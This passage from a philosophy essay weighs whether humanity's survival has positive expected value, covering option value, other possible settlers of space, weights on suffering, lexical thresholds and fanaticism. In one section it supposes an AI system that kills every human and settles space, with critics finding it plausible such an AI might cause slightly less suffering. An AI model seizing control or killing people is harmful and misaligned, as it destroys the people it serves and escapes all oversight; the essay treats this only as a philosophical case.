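Shulman's default assumption is that *H* = *D*, which makes *x* equal to 1, far below the break-even point of 15. The worst pains seem more intense than the best pleasures, which suggests otherwise, but Shulman attributes this to evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's expected number of offspring far more than a single mating increases it, so natural selection made the pain stronger than the pleasure. An engineer trying to maximize pleasure faces no such constraint. If that is right, a classical utilitarian needs benevolence to be only moderately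 more common than cruelty among those who shape the future for its expected value to be positive.

In the comments, a reader objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might be intrinsically harder to produce and maintain. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to bodily damage, and that artificial minds need not share that connection. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether any engineering could produce a pleasure to match the worst pain. If pleasure is only relief from needs and desires, there may be nothing better than complete contentment.

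Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether a joule can produce more units of fear or more units of pride, when nobody has said what such a unit would be. One proposal uses the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure or pain as the unit, but a machine that produced a huge number of barely noticeable differences might not suffer very badly in any sense that matters. Knutsson adds that *H* and *D* leave out the cost of designing and building the hardware, which could be lower for pain. And since they measure totals, the most efficient hedonium might consist of countless mild pleasures, while the worst possible pain might still be far more intense than any pleasure.

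People therefore assume symmetry as a starting point, for lack of evidence either way. This assumption blocks one argument for pessimism, because the intensity of animal pain is little evidence of what engineers could build. But the quantities of hedonium and dolorium may also be linked. Another reader of Shulman observed that if a faction wants to create vast amounts of pleasure, a rival could blackmail it by threatening to create vast amounts of pain. If nobody cares about either, such threats are useless, and there will be little hedonium or dolorium. The futures with the most deliberately created happiness could therefore also have the greatest risk of deliberately created misery.

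### Leaving the decision to later generations

Someone who can't tell whether the future will be good might want to keep humanity going and let wiser descendants decide. In 2013 Bostrom argued that people who are deeply unsure about their ultimate aims should value humanity's future ability to recognize what is good and steer toward it. Survival would then have "option value", because it keeps open a choice that extinction would permanently close. Descendants who discovered that settling space would do more harm than good could decide to stay at home, or even let humanity die out.

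*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a philosophy master's thesis, replies that leaving the choice to our descendants only works if they are able and motivated to change course. They would need to see that the future looked bad, care enough to stop it and be coordinated enough that no group went ahead anyway. A civilization like that would probably have a good future in any case. In the futures people fear most, the rulers are cruel or indifferent, or nobody is in control, so nobody will use the option to change course.

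Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this reply and illustrate it with a made-up example. They suppose a person thinks reflection is equally likely to lead to a suffering-focused view or to a "balanced" one that also values creating happiness, and that good and indifferent agents are equally likely to control the future. The table shows the value of settling space in each of the four equally likely cases.

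| Who is in control | Correct view after reflection | Without the option to stop | With the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agents | Suffering-focused | −100 | −100 |
| Indifferent agents | Balanced | −5 | −5 |
| Good agents | Suffering-focused | −10 | 0 |
| Good agents | Balanced | 100 | 100 |

The average rises from −3.75 to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. It removes a loss of 10 in one case but does not change the loss of 100. In a separate model, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of being between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07. The option is worth more to people whose doubts are mainly moral, since good successors could resolve those doubts, than to people who doubt that good successors will be in charge. The critics do not dispute this part of the article, one of the few points of agreement in the debate.

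### Who else might settle space

So far extinction has been assigned a value of zero. That is wrong if other beings would settle the space that humans left empty, such as another species that evolves on Earth, aliens, or an AI system that outlives its makers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that people's considered values probably depend in part on being human, so they should expect to like these alternatives less than settlement by humanity's descendants. In that case, pessimists should object less to human survival, because extinction would not rid the universe of suffering.

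How much less negative survival becomes depends on how likely others are to settle the same region if humans die out, and on how bad their settlement would be compared with human settlement. Suppose settlement by humans is worth −1 and the chance of others settling the region if humans die out is 20%. Survival is then the lesser evil only if settlement by the others would be more than five times as bad (0.2 × 5 = 1). Other settlers would also arrive later, perhaps by millions or billions of years, and so reach less of space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that beings with alien values would tend to create less of everything humans care about, including suffering. This makes a factor of five hard to defend, though they claim only that pessimists should adjust their estimate, not that the adjustment always changes its sign.

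An AI system that killed everyone and then settled space itself would be a special case. It would take over immediately, so the 20% would be close to 100%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think preventing this is probably good even on the most skeptical moral view they consider. Critics are less certain, and find it plausible that an AI with goals unrelated to human ones would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

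Future humans might also find suffering that already exists elsewhere and relieve it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a rough estimate, which they call "wild guesses". They give a 20% chance that the universe is already full of things people would care about on reflection, in which case altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on relieving the bad ones. They assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on the opposite. For each unit of altruistic spending, the agents would create 1/40 = 2.5% of a unit of new disvalue and relieve about 20% × 25% = 5% of a unit. For someone who cares only about reducing what is bad, humanity would do twice as much good as harm.

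The estimate depends heavily on the ratio of 40 to 1. On the same assumptions, harm and relief are equal at about 20 to 1, and at 10 to 1 humanity creates twice as much disvalue as it relieves. Critics think even 10 to 1 may be optimistic, because some spending counted as altruistic could go toward creating more living beings, including miserable ones. None of these ratios is based on data, so the estimate mainly shows that a suffering-focused person could have a reason to want humanity to survive.

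### Survival and quality as separate goals

If *V* is the expected value of the future given survival, a small rise in the probability of survival changes the overall expected value by that rise times *V*. With the numbers at the start of this section (*p* = 30%, *q* = 2%) and *x* = 20, *V* is −0.1, so a ten-point rise in the probability of survival lowers the expected value by 0.01. Halving *q* would raise *V* to 0.1 and make survival worth protecting.

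Even people who conclude that *V* is negative have strong reasons not to try to cause extinction. The critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz reject any such attempt, especially a violent one. It could fail and leave behind a more brutal world, it would put the cause of reducing suffering in conflict with almost everyone else, and it would stake humanity's future on an estimate that could easily be wrong. In their view, pessimists should leave extinction risk alone and work to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

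Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that, in practice, preventing extinction and improving the long-term future often go together. Efforts to prevent extinction by pandemics or nuclear war also prevent smaller catastrophes that could leave civilization with worse values, and a rough calculation suggests that this increases the long-term value of those efforts by about half. Such efforts also tend to encourage international cooperation. This is plausible, but people who mainly want cooperation could promote it directly. These side effects show that preventing extinction may do good even on a pessimistic view of the future, but not that it is the best use of additional money.

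Even if *V* is positive, improving the future could matter more than making survival more likely. MacAskill's *Supplement* (2026) approximates the expected value of the future as the product of "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if that happens. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives an example with an 80% chance of survival and a future that is on average 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the entire risk to survival.

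These figures compare the sizes of two problems but don't measure how hard they are to solve. Nobody knows how to bring about the best feasible future, and MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against giving Flourishing priority. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in importance. The essays also concentrate on making good futures better. S-risks fall under Flourishing in this scheme because they concern what happens if humanity survives, but someone who wants to prevent them may favor quite different projects from someone who wants to make a pleasant future wonderful.

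In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a week-long debate and vote on whether additional effort does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by raising the value of futures in which "we" survive (*Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). The organizers defined "we" as all intelligent life originating on Earth, including digital minds. Several participants noted that if an AI system killed every human but survived, this might not count as extinction. One said in the *Discussion Thread* that he had ignored the definition for that reason. Another accepted it and concluded that most work on the dangers of AI is about the quality of the future rather than extinction.

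The commenters who favored preventing extinction mostly gave practical reasons. Some thought that extinction is one of the very few events whose effects will certainly last, and one doubted that people today can control the values of a superintelligent AI. A participant who disagreed called the far future "net negative on average" on its current course, so that preventing extinction would only multiply the harm. Others thought the future was probably good but were more confident that improving it would help. One participant agreed that increasing the value of good futures was probably more important, but thought it was much harder.

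## How much suffering weighs against happiness

The break-even number *x* in the last section combined how much suffering a terrible future contains with how heavily that suffering counts. Philosophers have four main positions on how heavily it counts, the weight *w*, and a single imaginary world is nearly enough to distinguish them. In this world, a billion people live happy lives worth 50 each, and one person lives a life of torture, worth −1,000 before any extra weight.

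Classical utilitarianism weighs suffering and happiness equally, so the total is 50 billion − 1,000. The tortured life barely changes the total, and the world is far better than an empty one. If suffering gets a higher but finite weight *w* (sometimes called weak negative utilitarianism), the total is 50 billion − 1,000*w*, which is positive for any *w* below 50 million. Someone who counts suffering ten thousand times as heavily as happiness therefore still agrees with the classical utilitarian that this world is better than an empty one.

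A lexical threshold is a level of suffering so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. The term refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Likewise, happiness matters only when comparing outcomes with equal amounts of suffering beyond the threshold. If torture is beyond the threshold, the world is worse than an empty one because it contains torture, and adding a trillion happy lives would not change that.

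Strict negative utilitarianism gives happiness no weight, so one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains less suffering. It treats minor pains differently from a lexical threshold view, as the last column of the table shows.

| Position | A billion happy lives and one life of torture | A billion happy lives, one of which includes a headache |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | Better than an empty world | Better |
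| Higher finite weight | Better if *w* is below 50 million | Better for any plausible *w* |
| Lexical threshold | Worse | Better |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Worse | Worse |

Strict negative utilitarianism gives no weight to happiness, which seems plainly good. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, denies that this leaves out anything good. He says that he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral, and that even his major accomplishments mainly brought relief. When other people call a pleasant experience positive, he thinks they may just be labeling it differently, and he is unsure how to take the disagreement further. His report could be accurate about his own life, but it gives people who find some experiences positively good little reason to change their minds.

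### Arguments for extra weight

If a couple know that any child they had would live in constant agony, they have a strong reason not to have one. If they know the child would be happy, few people think it would be wrong for them to stay childless. The procreation asymmetry generalizes these judgments into the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy life is neutral. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) traces the claim about happy lives to Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that people are "neutral about making happy people". One defense of the asymmetry is that a miserable person has a complaint about having been created, but nobody exists to complain when a happy person is not created. Theron Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* develops a version in which the suffering in a life can make it wrong to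 create that life, while the happiness in it can make creating it permissible but not required.

If nobody exists yet, the asymmetry implies that it is bad to create the billion happy lives along with the tortured one, because the happy lives add nothing to offset the torture. The asymmetry concerns only the creation of people, so someone could accept it and still weigh pain and pleasure equally in the lives of people who exist anyway. This distinction hardly matters for the far future, since nearly everyone in it has yet to be created. Some philosophers therefore think that the asymmetry favors extinction, though others dispute this.

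The neutral half of the asymmetry also has a logical problem. If adding a person at welfare level 40 and adding the same person at level 50 are both exactly as good as adding nobody, then the two additions must be equally good. But a life at level 50 is clearly better. Defenders can answer that adding a happy person is neither better nor worse than adding nobody, but also not exactly as good.

Another argument rests on the separateness of people. A patient who accepts a painful operation for the sake of later enjoyment gets something in return for the pain, but a person who is tortured while others enjoy themselves does not. Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, complains that people who believe such goods can outweigh suffering rarely explain in what sense they do or what justifies the claim.

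A well-known illustration is Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), in which the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room. A few citizens leave when they learn of it. Readers who sympathize with them may seem to believe in a lexical threshold. Mogensen (2022, *The weight of suffering*) thinks a better explanation for this sympathy is that the citizens wrong the child by using it for their own benefit. Leaving does nothing to help the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit. If the child lived in a distant country and the city did not depend on its suffering, but rescuing it would destroy the city's happiness, Mogensen would no longer feel that the happiness was insufficient to outweigh the suffering. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that his own intuition about such cases stays the same after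 this kind of change.

The argument from separate people may also have implications that are hard to accept. If one person's pleasure can never make up for another's pain, a single headache is enough to make an otherwise blissful world bad overall. A central assumption in the case for worrying about s-risks is that a trillion victims are much worse than a thousand, but it is unclear why that would be true if goods and harms do not add up across people.

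A third argument concerns risk. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) imagines rushing a badly injured person to the hospital. This puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk, but seems right if it is likely to save the passenger from chronic pain. Driving the same way only to make someone's pleasure more intense would be much harder to justify. Knutsson calls a benefit "pure" if it does not reduce anything bad, and suggests that being created with a happy life may be a pure benefit. If so, expanding into space to create happy people would expose others to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for the sake of a pure benefit.

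This argument concerns what people may do to one another, and it does not require a large *w*. Someone could think that the future will probably be wonderful and still object to gambling with other people's lives to bring it about. But an absolute rule against such gambles would forbid having children, since any child might have a terrible life. Knutsson treats the lack of consent as something that good enough reasons can override, which leaves open how good those reasons must be.

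### From plausible premises to a lexical threshold

Mogensen derives a lexical threshold from general principles, although he does not endorse the result. Let *T* be a life of torture and *L* a life that is only barely not worth living. The argument has two main premises:

- Some number of *T* lives is worse than any number of *L* lives. People who accept this typically do so because they cannot believe the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which is that ten billion lives of unbroken agony would be better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living.
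- Enough bad lives can outweigh any group of happy lives, even if each bad life is only barely bad.

Mogensen also assumes that any two populations are comparable (completeness), that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whose lives are the same in both populations don't affect which is better (separability).

1. Suppose that one *T* life is at least as good as some number *k* of *L* lives. By separability, two *T* lives are at least as good as one *T* life and *k* *L* lives, which in turn are at least as good as 2*k* *L* lives. Repeating this shows that any number *m* of *T* lives is at least as good as *mk* *L* lives, which contradicts the first premise. A single *T* life must therefore be worse than any number of *L* lives.
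2. Take any happy population, such as a billion people. By the second premise, there is some number *n* of *L* lives that would make it worse to add the whole group than to add nobody. Now replace those *n* lives with a single *T* life, which is worse still. Adding a billion happy lives and one life of torture is therefore worse than adding nobody.

Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with this conclusion is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since some future lives will almost certainly be that bad. A defender could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever suffer so much, or point out that a ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what anyone should do. Giving up completeness does not help much either, since the remaining premises still imply that there is some number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness can outweigh. Suppose that number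 is ten billion. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people, so the expected number of tortured lives would exceed ten billion if each person's chance of such a life were above 10^−18.

The total view avoids the conclusion by rejecting the first premise. If *T* is −1,000 and *L* is −1, then 1,001 *L* lives are worse than one *T* life. Lexical total utilitarianism instead rejects the second premise. It gives each life two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for minor pleasures and pains. The minor score matters only when the important scores are equal (or nearly equal, in some versions). If a flourishing life scores (5, 20) and a barely bad one scores (0, −1), no number of barely bad lives can cancel the flourishing one.

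The second premise also matters for judging the present world. Mogensen cites estimates that 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens are alive at any time. Assuming most animal lives are barely bad, together they could outweigh all human happiness if the premise is true, but not necessarily if it is false.

The first premise is the more questionable one here because it already contains a kind of lexical threshold, on which some suffering is worse than any amount of milder suffering. The proof shows that anyone who accepts this premise will find it hard to deny that the same suffering also outweighs any amount of happiness, but it gives a committed classical utilitarian little reason to accept either claim.

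### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The total view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is even more disturbing than the Repugnant Conclusion. According to this conclusion, for any population of excellent lives and any number of horrible lives, there is a better population made up of those horrible lives and enough lives barely worth living.

For example, ten billion people at level 100 have a total of 10^12. Ten billion people at −1,000 have a total of −10^13, but adding 10^14 people at level 0.2 contributes 2 × 10^13. The mixed population's total is then 10^13, ten times that of the excellent one. A larger finite weight on suffering only increases the number of extra lives required. If *w* is 1,000, the horrible lives contribute −10^16, and 10^17 people at level 0.2 are enough to outweigh them.

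This is a serious problem for the total view, because a future with an astronomical number of victims could still count as a success if it also contained an even larger number of mediocre lives. A lexical threshold rules this out if the horrible lives are beyond it. A limit on how much value happy lives can add, which a later section discusses, can also rule it out. A critical level helps too, because lives just above zero then count as negative, but it leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. If the critical level is 10, 10^10 people at −1,000 contribute about −10^13, while 10^13 people at level 5 contribute −5 × 10^13. Creating the tortured population would then count as better than creating the one in which everyone has a life worth living.

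### The world-exploder

The best-known objection to strict negative utilitarianism is that it implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly, since the dead do not suffer. R. N. Smart published this argument in English in 1958, and the imagined killer became known as the benevolent world-exploder. Knutsson notes that Ingemar Hedenius had made the same argument in Swedish in 1955, against his own view that some evils are too great for any good to counterbalance.

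Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has a parallel problem. On that view, it would be right to painlessly kill everyone in a paradise without suffering and replace them with slightly happier beings, if this raised total happiness from 100 to 101. Knutsson finds this worse than the original case, since killing to prevent great suffering (as in euthanasia) is usually less objectionable than killing to create more happiness. He also argues that the usual defenses, such as the claim that killing everyone would rarely be the best option in practice, help both theories about equally.

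This answer is convincing about the killing, because both theories judge acts only by the resulting welfare. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* says that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson concedes that many common objections have such parallels, and that he looks for counterexamples that affect only the negative view. It argues that these have classical parallels too. But even when no one is killed, strict negative utilitarianism implies that an empty world is better than a paradise in which someone once has a headache, and classical utilitarianism does not. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid a duty to end all sentient life by revising the negative theory to focus on frustrated needs instead of suffering.

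### Ord's case and the problem of units

In his 2013 essay to fellow effective altruists, *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* disputes this, quoting Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who call themselves members of "the negative utilitarian family", and J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian". Knutsson criticizes Ord for making strong claims without pointing readers to the published work that challenges them. The quotations show that Ord's claim was too sweeping, at least for the broader family of negative views. But the number of supporters a theory has is weak evidence about whether it is true.

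Ord has a stronger objection to giving suffering a finite extra weight. If happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, it is unclear what it means to say that one unit of suffering counts twice as much as one unit of happiness. Benthamite, who makes videos about effective altruism, suggests defining the units by imagining the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and the brain that would suffer most if built from the same number. But comparing how much happiness and suffering matter can produce doesn't show that the two units are morally equal.

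The units could instead come from people's own choices, so that a pain and a pleasure are equal if a person would only just accept the pain to get the pleasure. Equal weighting then follows almost by definition, and a negative utilitarian has to overrule people's judgments about their own lives. Caviola and colleagues give the example of a life that is 95% happiness and 5% suffering. The person living it may be glad to be alive, but strict negative utilitarianism counts the life as bad overall.

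Using people's own choices to set the exchange rate does not always favor equal weighting, though. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a small survey that asked 99 people whether they would accept one minute of extreme suffering in exchange for additional happy years of life. About 45% said no number of years would be enough. Many people therefore seem to have a lexical threshold.

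### From torture to mild pain in small steps

The main objection to lexical thresholds uses a scale of pain from 100 (torture) down to 1 (a faint ache). It seems worse for a thousand people to suffer at level 99 than for one person to suffer equally long at level 100, and worse still for a million to suffer at level 98. After 99 steps, 10^297 people have a faint ache. If each step makes things worse, transitivity implies that these aches are worse than one person's torture. Enough happiness can outweigh these aches, so it can also outweigh the torture.

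A defender of the threshold has to say that somewhere in the series one person's pain is worse than slightly milder pain in any number of people. They could instead reject transitivity, but Mogensen says he cannot take that seriously. They could also say that some outcomes in the middle of the series are neither better nor worse than each other, which breaks the chain of comparisons without a sharp line. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes an essay on the various views that place a lexical difference between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering.

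Small differences also cause trouble for the total view. Thornley points out that if a long and turbulent life is just barely good overall, the pain of one extra hangnail can make it bad. Any number of lives without the hangnail is then better than any number with it. This makes the objection to lexical thresholds less decisive, but the thresholds are still more troubling, because a single life just above or below zero barely changes the total, while one slightly worse life at a lexical threshold outweighs all the happiness there could ever be.

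### Imprecise exchange rates

Thornley proposes the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, on which there is often no exact fact about how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. In his example, a child who has to finish some Brussels sprouts to get dessert may find this neither worth it nor not worth it, and removing one sprout may not change that. On this view there is a range of acceptable weights, and one outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good on every weight in the range and better on at least one.

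In Thornley's illustration, the weights of happiness and suffering add up to 1 and each is between 0.4 and 0.6, so *w* lies between 2/3 (0.4/0.6) and 3/2 (0.6/0.4). A life with 6 units of suffering is good if it has more than 9 units of happiness and bad if it has fewer than 4. In between, creating the life is neither better nor worse than creating nobody, but it isn't exactly as good either.

This approach falls between using a single exchange rate and refusing to trade at all. In the earlier example, with expected future happiness of 60 and expected suffering of 10, survival is good at every weight in Thornley's range. If the range ran from 1 to 20, the result would vary from 50 to −140, and survival would be neither better nor worse than extinction. That may be an honest answer, but it doesn't help someone decide how much effort to put into preventing extinction.

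The view also avoids some versions of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A life with 50 units of happiness and 45 of suffering is barely good on equal weighting, but on Thornley's range it is neither good nor bad, so no number of such lives can definitely make up for torture. Enough lives with a tiny amount of happiness and no suffering can still make up for it, because they are good at every exchange rate. Thornley accepts a similar implication for the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion. He suggests picturing such lives as dreamless sleep with one small pleasure, which makes the conclusion less repugnant to him, but this helps less when the population also includes torture victims.

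### How people trade happiness against suffering

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants. The participants in the studies described here were all in the United States. One study divided 474 people into two groups. The first group imagined a world of 1,000 people who constantly feel either as if they are falling in love or as if they are being tortured. On average, they said that 75.6% would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world, which is about three happy people for each unhappy one. The second group answered the same question about the share of happy time in each person's life, and their average was 75.0%. This is some evidence against the idea that people object more strongly to suffering when somebody else gets the benefit.

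These answers may show only that torture seems more intense than falling in love. Another study therefore asked 278 people to consider mild happiness and mild suffering of exactly equal intensity. Among those who judged a whole population, the required share of happy people fell to 61.8%, or about 1.6 to one, so part of the asymmetry remained. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, which is what equal weighting implies.

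These percentages do not give an exact *w*. In a further study, 356 people saw a scale from −100 to +100, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. Anyone who took the scale literally and weighted happiness and suffering equally would require 99% of people to be happy if the happiness was very mild and the suffering as bad as possible, and only about 1% in the reverse case. The average answers were 82% and 62%, so participants were evidently not calculating this way.

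The asymmetry disappeared when the question was about adding one person. A group of 157 people rated how adding someone would change a world of a million people with neutral lives, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person got an average rating of 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one got 3.08, about equally far from the midpoint of 4. The result was similar when 369 other participants considered adding someone to an empty world or to one with 10 billion people. Most people therefore do not seem to share the procreation asymmetry, at least when asked this way.

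The asymmetry returned for large populations. Another 789 people compared civilizations that differed only in size, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). For happy civilizations, the average fell from 5.12 (1,000 people against 10,000) to 3.71 (one billion against ten billion), so in the largest comparison people slightly preferred fewer happy people. For unhappy civilizations, it fell from 3.04 to 2.32, so people preferred the smaller population more strongly as the numbers grew. Worries about overcrowding may explain part of this, even though the instructions ruled out such problems.

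The phrasing of the question may also explain some of the results. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two experts to evaluate the experiments. According to Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval. of Caviola et al, 2022*, one of them, Stijn Bruers, suggested also asking what percentages would make the world negative overall. If people answered that 75% would have to be unhappy, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike, with a wide range in which the world is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. That would fit imprecise exchange rates better than a weight of three on suffering. The other evaluator objected that an average of very different moral views may not be anyone's view. Reinstein found no follow-up studies.

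People can give much higher ratios when asked about actively creating a world. In a pilot study by Caviola and colleagues, 172 people required an average of about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. In the example with expected happiness of 60 and expected suffering of 10, survival has positive value if *w* is below 6. The ratios of 1.6 and 3 are below 6 and 100 is far above it, so the surveys don't show whether most people's values favor survival in that example.

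## Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Whatever weight *w* a person gives to suffering, the term *wqB* in the formula for the value of survival can be huge even when *q* is minute, if *B* is large enough. Suppose someone must choose between a certain loss of 10^6, such as a million lives of misery, and a one-in-a-trillion (10^−12) chance of losing 10^19. The gamble's expected loss is 10^−12 × 10^19 = 10^7, ten times the certain loss. According to expected value theory, accepting the certain loss is therefore the better choice, although there is a 99.9999999999% chance that doing so would prevent nothing.

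Philosophers call this kind of preference fanatical. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, distinguishes two forms:

- **Positive fanaticism:** for any finite gain *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is a finite gain *y* such that a chance *p* of *y* is better than *x* for certain.
- **Negative fanaticism:** for any finite loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is a finite loss *y* such that *x* for certain is better than a chance *p* of *y*.

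Both definitions require only that some sufficiently large *y* exists. A negative fanatic could therefore risk losing 10^19 when expected value theory advises against it, but accept the certain loss to avoid the same chance of losing 10^30. Expected value theory implies both forms of fanaticism if outcomes can be good or bad without limit. (The next section discusses views that set a limit.) A lexical threshold is even more extreme if it also applies to choices under risk, because any chance of a single tortured life then outweighs any amount of happiness.

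Russell thinks it is natural, but not inevitable, to accept both forms of fanaticism or neither. The negative form may be easier to accept because people often give something up to avoid a small risk. In Russell's example, Kayla has a cough that is probably from an allergy, but she skips her mother's birthday party because of the small chance of giving her grandfather COVID-19. Negative fanaticism extends this caution to every risk, however improbable, if the harm is great enough.

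To most people that seems absurd. Wilkinson (2020) replies in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites one study in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a risk-free one, and another in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These people were ignoring risks they should have counted. But their mistake about 1% does not show that ignoring a one-in-a-trillion chance is also a mistake, so the case for fanaticism rests on arguments from more general principles.

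### A chain of small trades

The simplest argument comes from the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead, who later developed it with Teruji Thomas. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* retells their story of a devil who visits a person with one year left to live. The devil offers a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is less than one in 10^21.

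The same chain works for harms. A million miserable lives for certain is bad, but a 99.9% chance of ten million seems worse, and a 99.8% chance of a hundred million worse again. If each step multiplies the number of victims by ten and the probability by 0.999, the probability falls below one in a trillion after 27,618 steps. If every step makes things worse, this tiny chance of a gigantic harm is worse than the certain million. The argument has two premises:

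- **Trade-offs:** a very slight reduction in the probability of a harm never makes up for a sufficiently great increase in its size.
- **Transitivity:** if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

Few philosophers want to give up transitivity. Someone who rejects the other premise must say that, at some point in the chain, a 0.1% cut in the probability is worth any increase in the number of victims. If that point came early, it could be right to lower the chance of a disaster from 50% to 49.95% even if doing so made the disaster a billion times worse, which is very hard to believe. If it came at a probability of one in a billion, this would be less shocking, since few people have a firm view about such odds. Wilkinson allows that rejecting this premise may seem a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism.

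He therefore adds a dilemma. Suppose a certain loss of a million is no better than a one-in-a-trillion chance of any loss, however large. If the same is true of every smaller certain loss, then a certain pinprick is no better than a one-in-a-trillion chance of a galaxy full of torture. There must also be two almost identical probabilities, between one in a trillion and certainty, such that a pinprick at the higher probability is no better than any horror at the lower one.

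Suppose that losing a million lives for certain is worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing any number of lives, however large, but that losing ten for certain is better than the same chance of some enormous loss. Multiplying both losses in the second comparison by 100,000 would then reverse the verdict. Wilkinson finds that incoherent, because on the total view each life counts the same however many others there are. Someone who thinks that value has a limit will say that scale does make a difference.

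### Ancient Egypt and distant planets

The remaining arguments use stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is always better than any option it stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to produce something at least that good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. For example, an option with equal chances of one or two victims dominates an option with equal chances of one or three. People can accept this principle and still be cautious or bold about most risks, and even critics of expected value theory usually accept it.

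It also seems obvious that a choice should not depend on things it cannot affect. Philosophers first used this idea against ranking populations by average welfare, in what they call the Egyptology objection. If we rank them that way, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Beckstead and Thomas found a similar problem for people who reject fanaticism.

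The table adapts Kosonen's version, which is about happy lives. Someone on Earth chooses between a certain loss of 1 and a 25% chance of losing 5. People on a distant planet, whom nobody on Earth can affect, face losses that depend on the same chance events.

| Probability | 25% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 18.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
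| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Certain loss plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gamble plus planet | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last two rows contain the same five totals, but the most probable total is the worst one, 5, with the gamble and the mildest, 1, with the certain loss. The certain loss therefore stochastically dominates the gamble once the planet is included. If the planet is irrelevant to the choice, the certain loss must also be better without it.

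The construction works for any probability, not just 25%, if the planet has enough possible outcomes. For a probability of one in a trillion, a trillion equally likely losses in steps of a million are enough. A certain loss of a million is then better than a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing slightly more than 10^18. Negative fanaticism therefore follows from stochastic dominance and Separability, Russell's name for the irrelevance of unaffected places.

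The events on the planet depend on the same chances as the gamble, which may seem suspicious. Wilkinson's version removes this link. He imagines someone who is unsure how much good or bad there was in ancient Egypt, and whose probability curve for it has very heavy tails, so that extreme amounts are not too improbable. Even if the certain loss is no better than the gamble on its own, it dominates the gamble once this unrelated uncertainty is added to both. A person who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance must therefore let the choice depend on how unsure they are about Egypt.

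They could let the known facts about Egypt matter too. This would violate Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known outcome to both options never changes which is better. Wilkinson considers this a more serious problem, because the right choice today would depend on what actually happened thousands of years ago.

### The Indology argument

Wilkinson's last argument replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley civilization, a Bronze Age society that archaeologists know much less about. A person could spend years on research to find out how its people fared. For harms, the argument runs as follows:

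1. If negative fanaticism is false, some certain loss is no better than a tiny chance of harm, however great the harm.
2. With the right kind of uncertainty about the Indus Valley, the certain loss is nevertheless the better option, by stochastic dominance.
3. Suppose research would settle exactly how good or bad life there was. Whatever the answer, it adds the same known amount to both options. By Background Independence, the certain loss would then be no better than the gamble.
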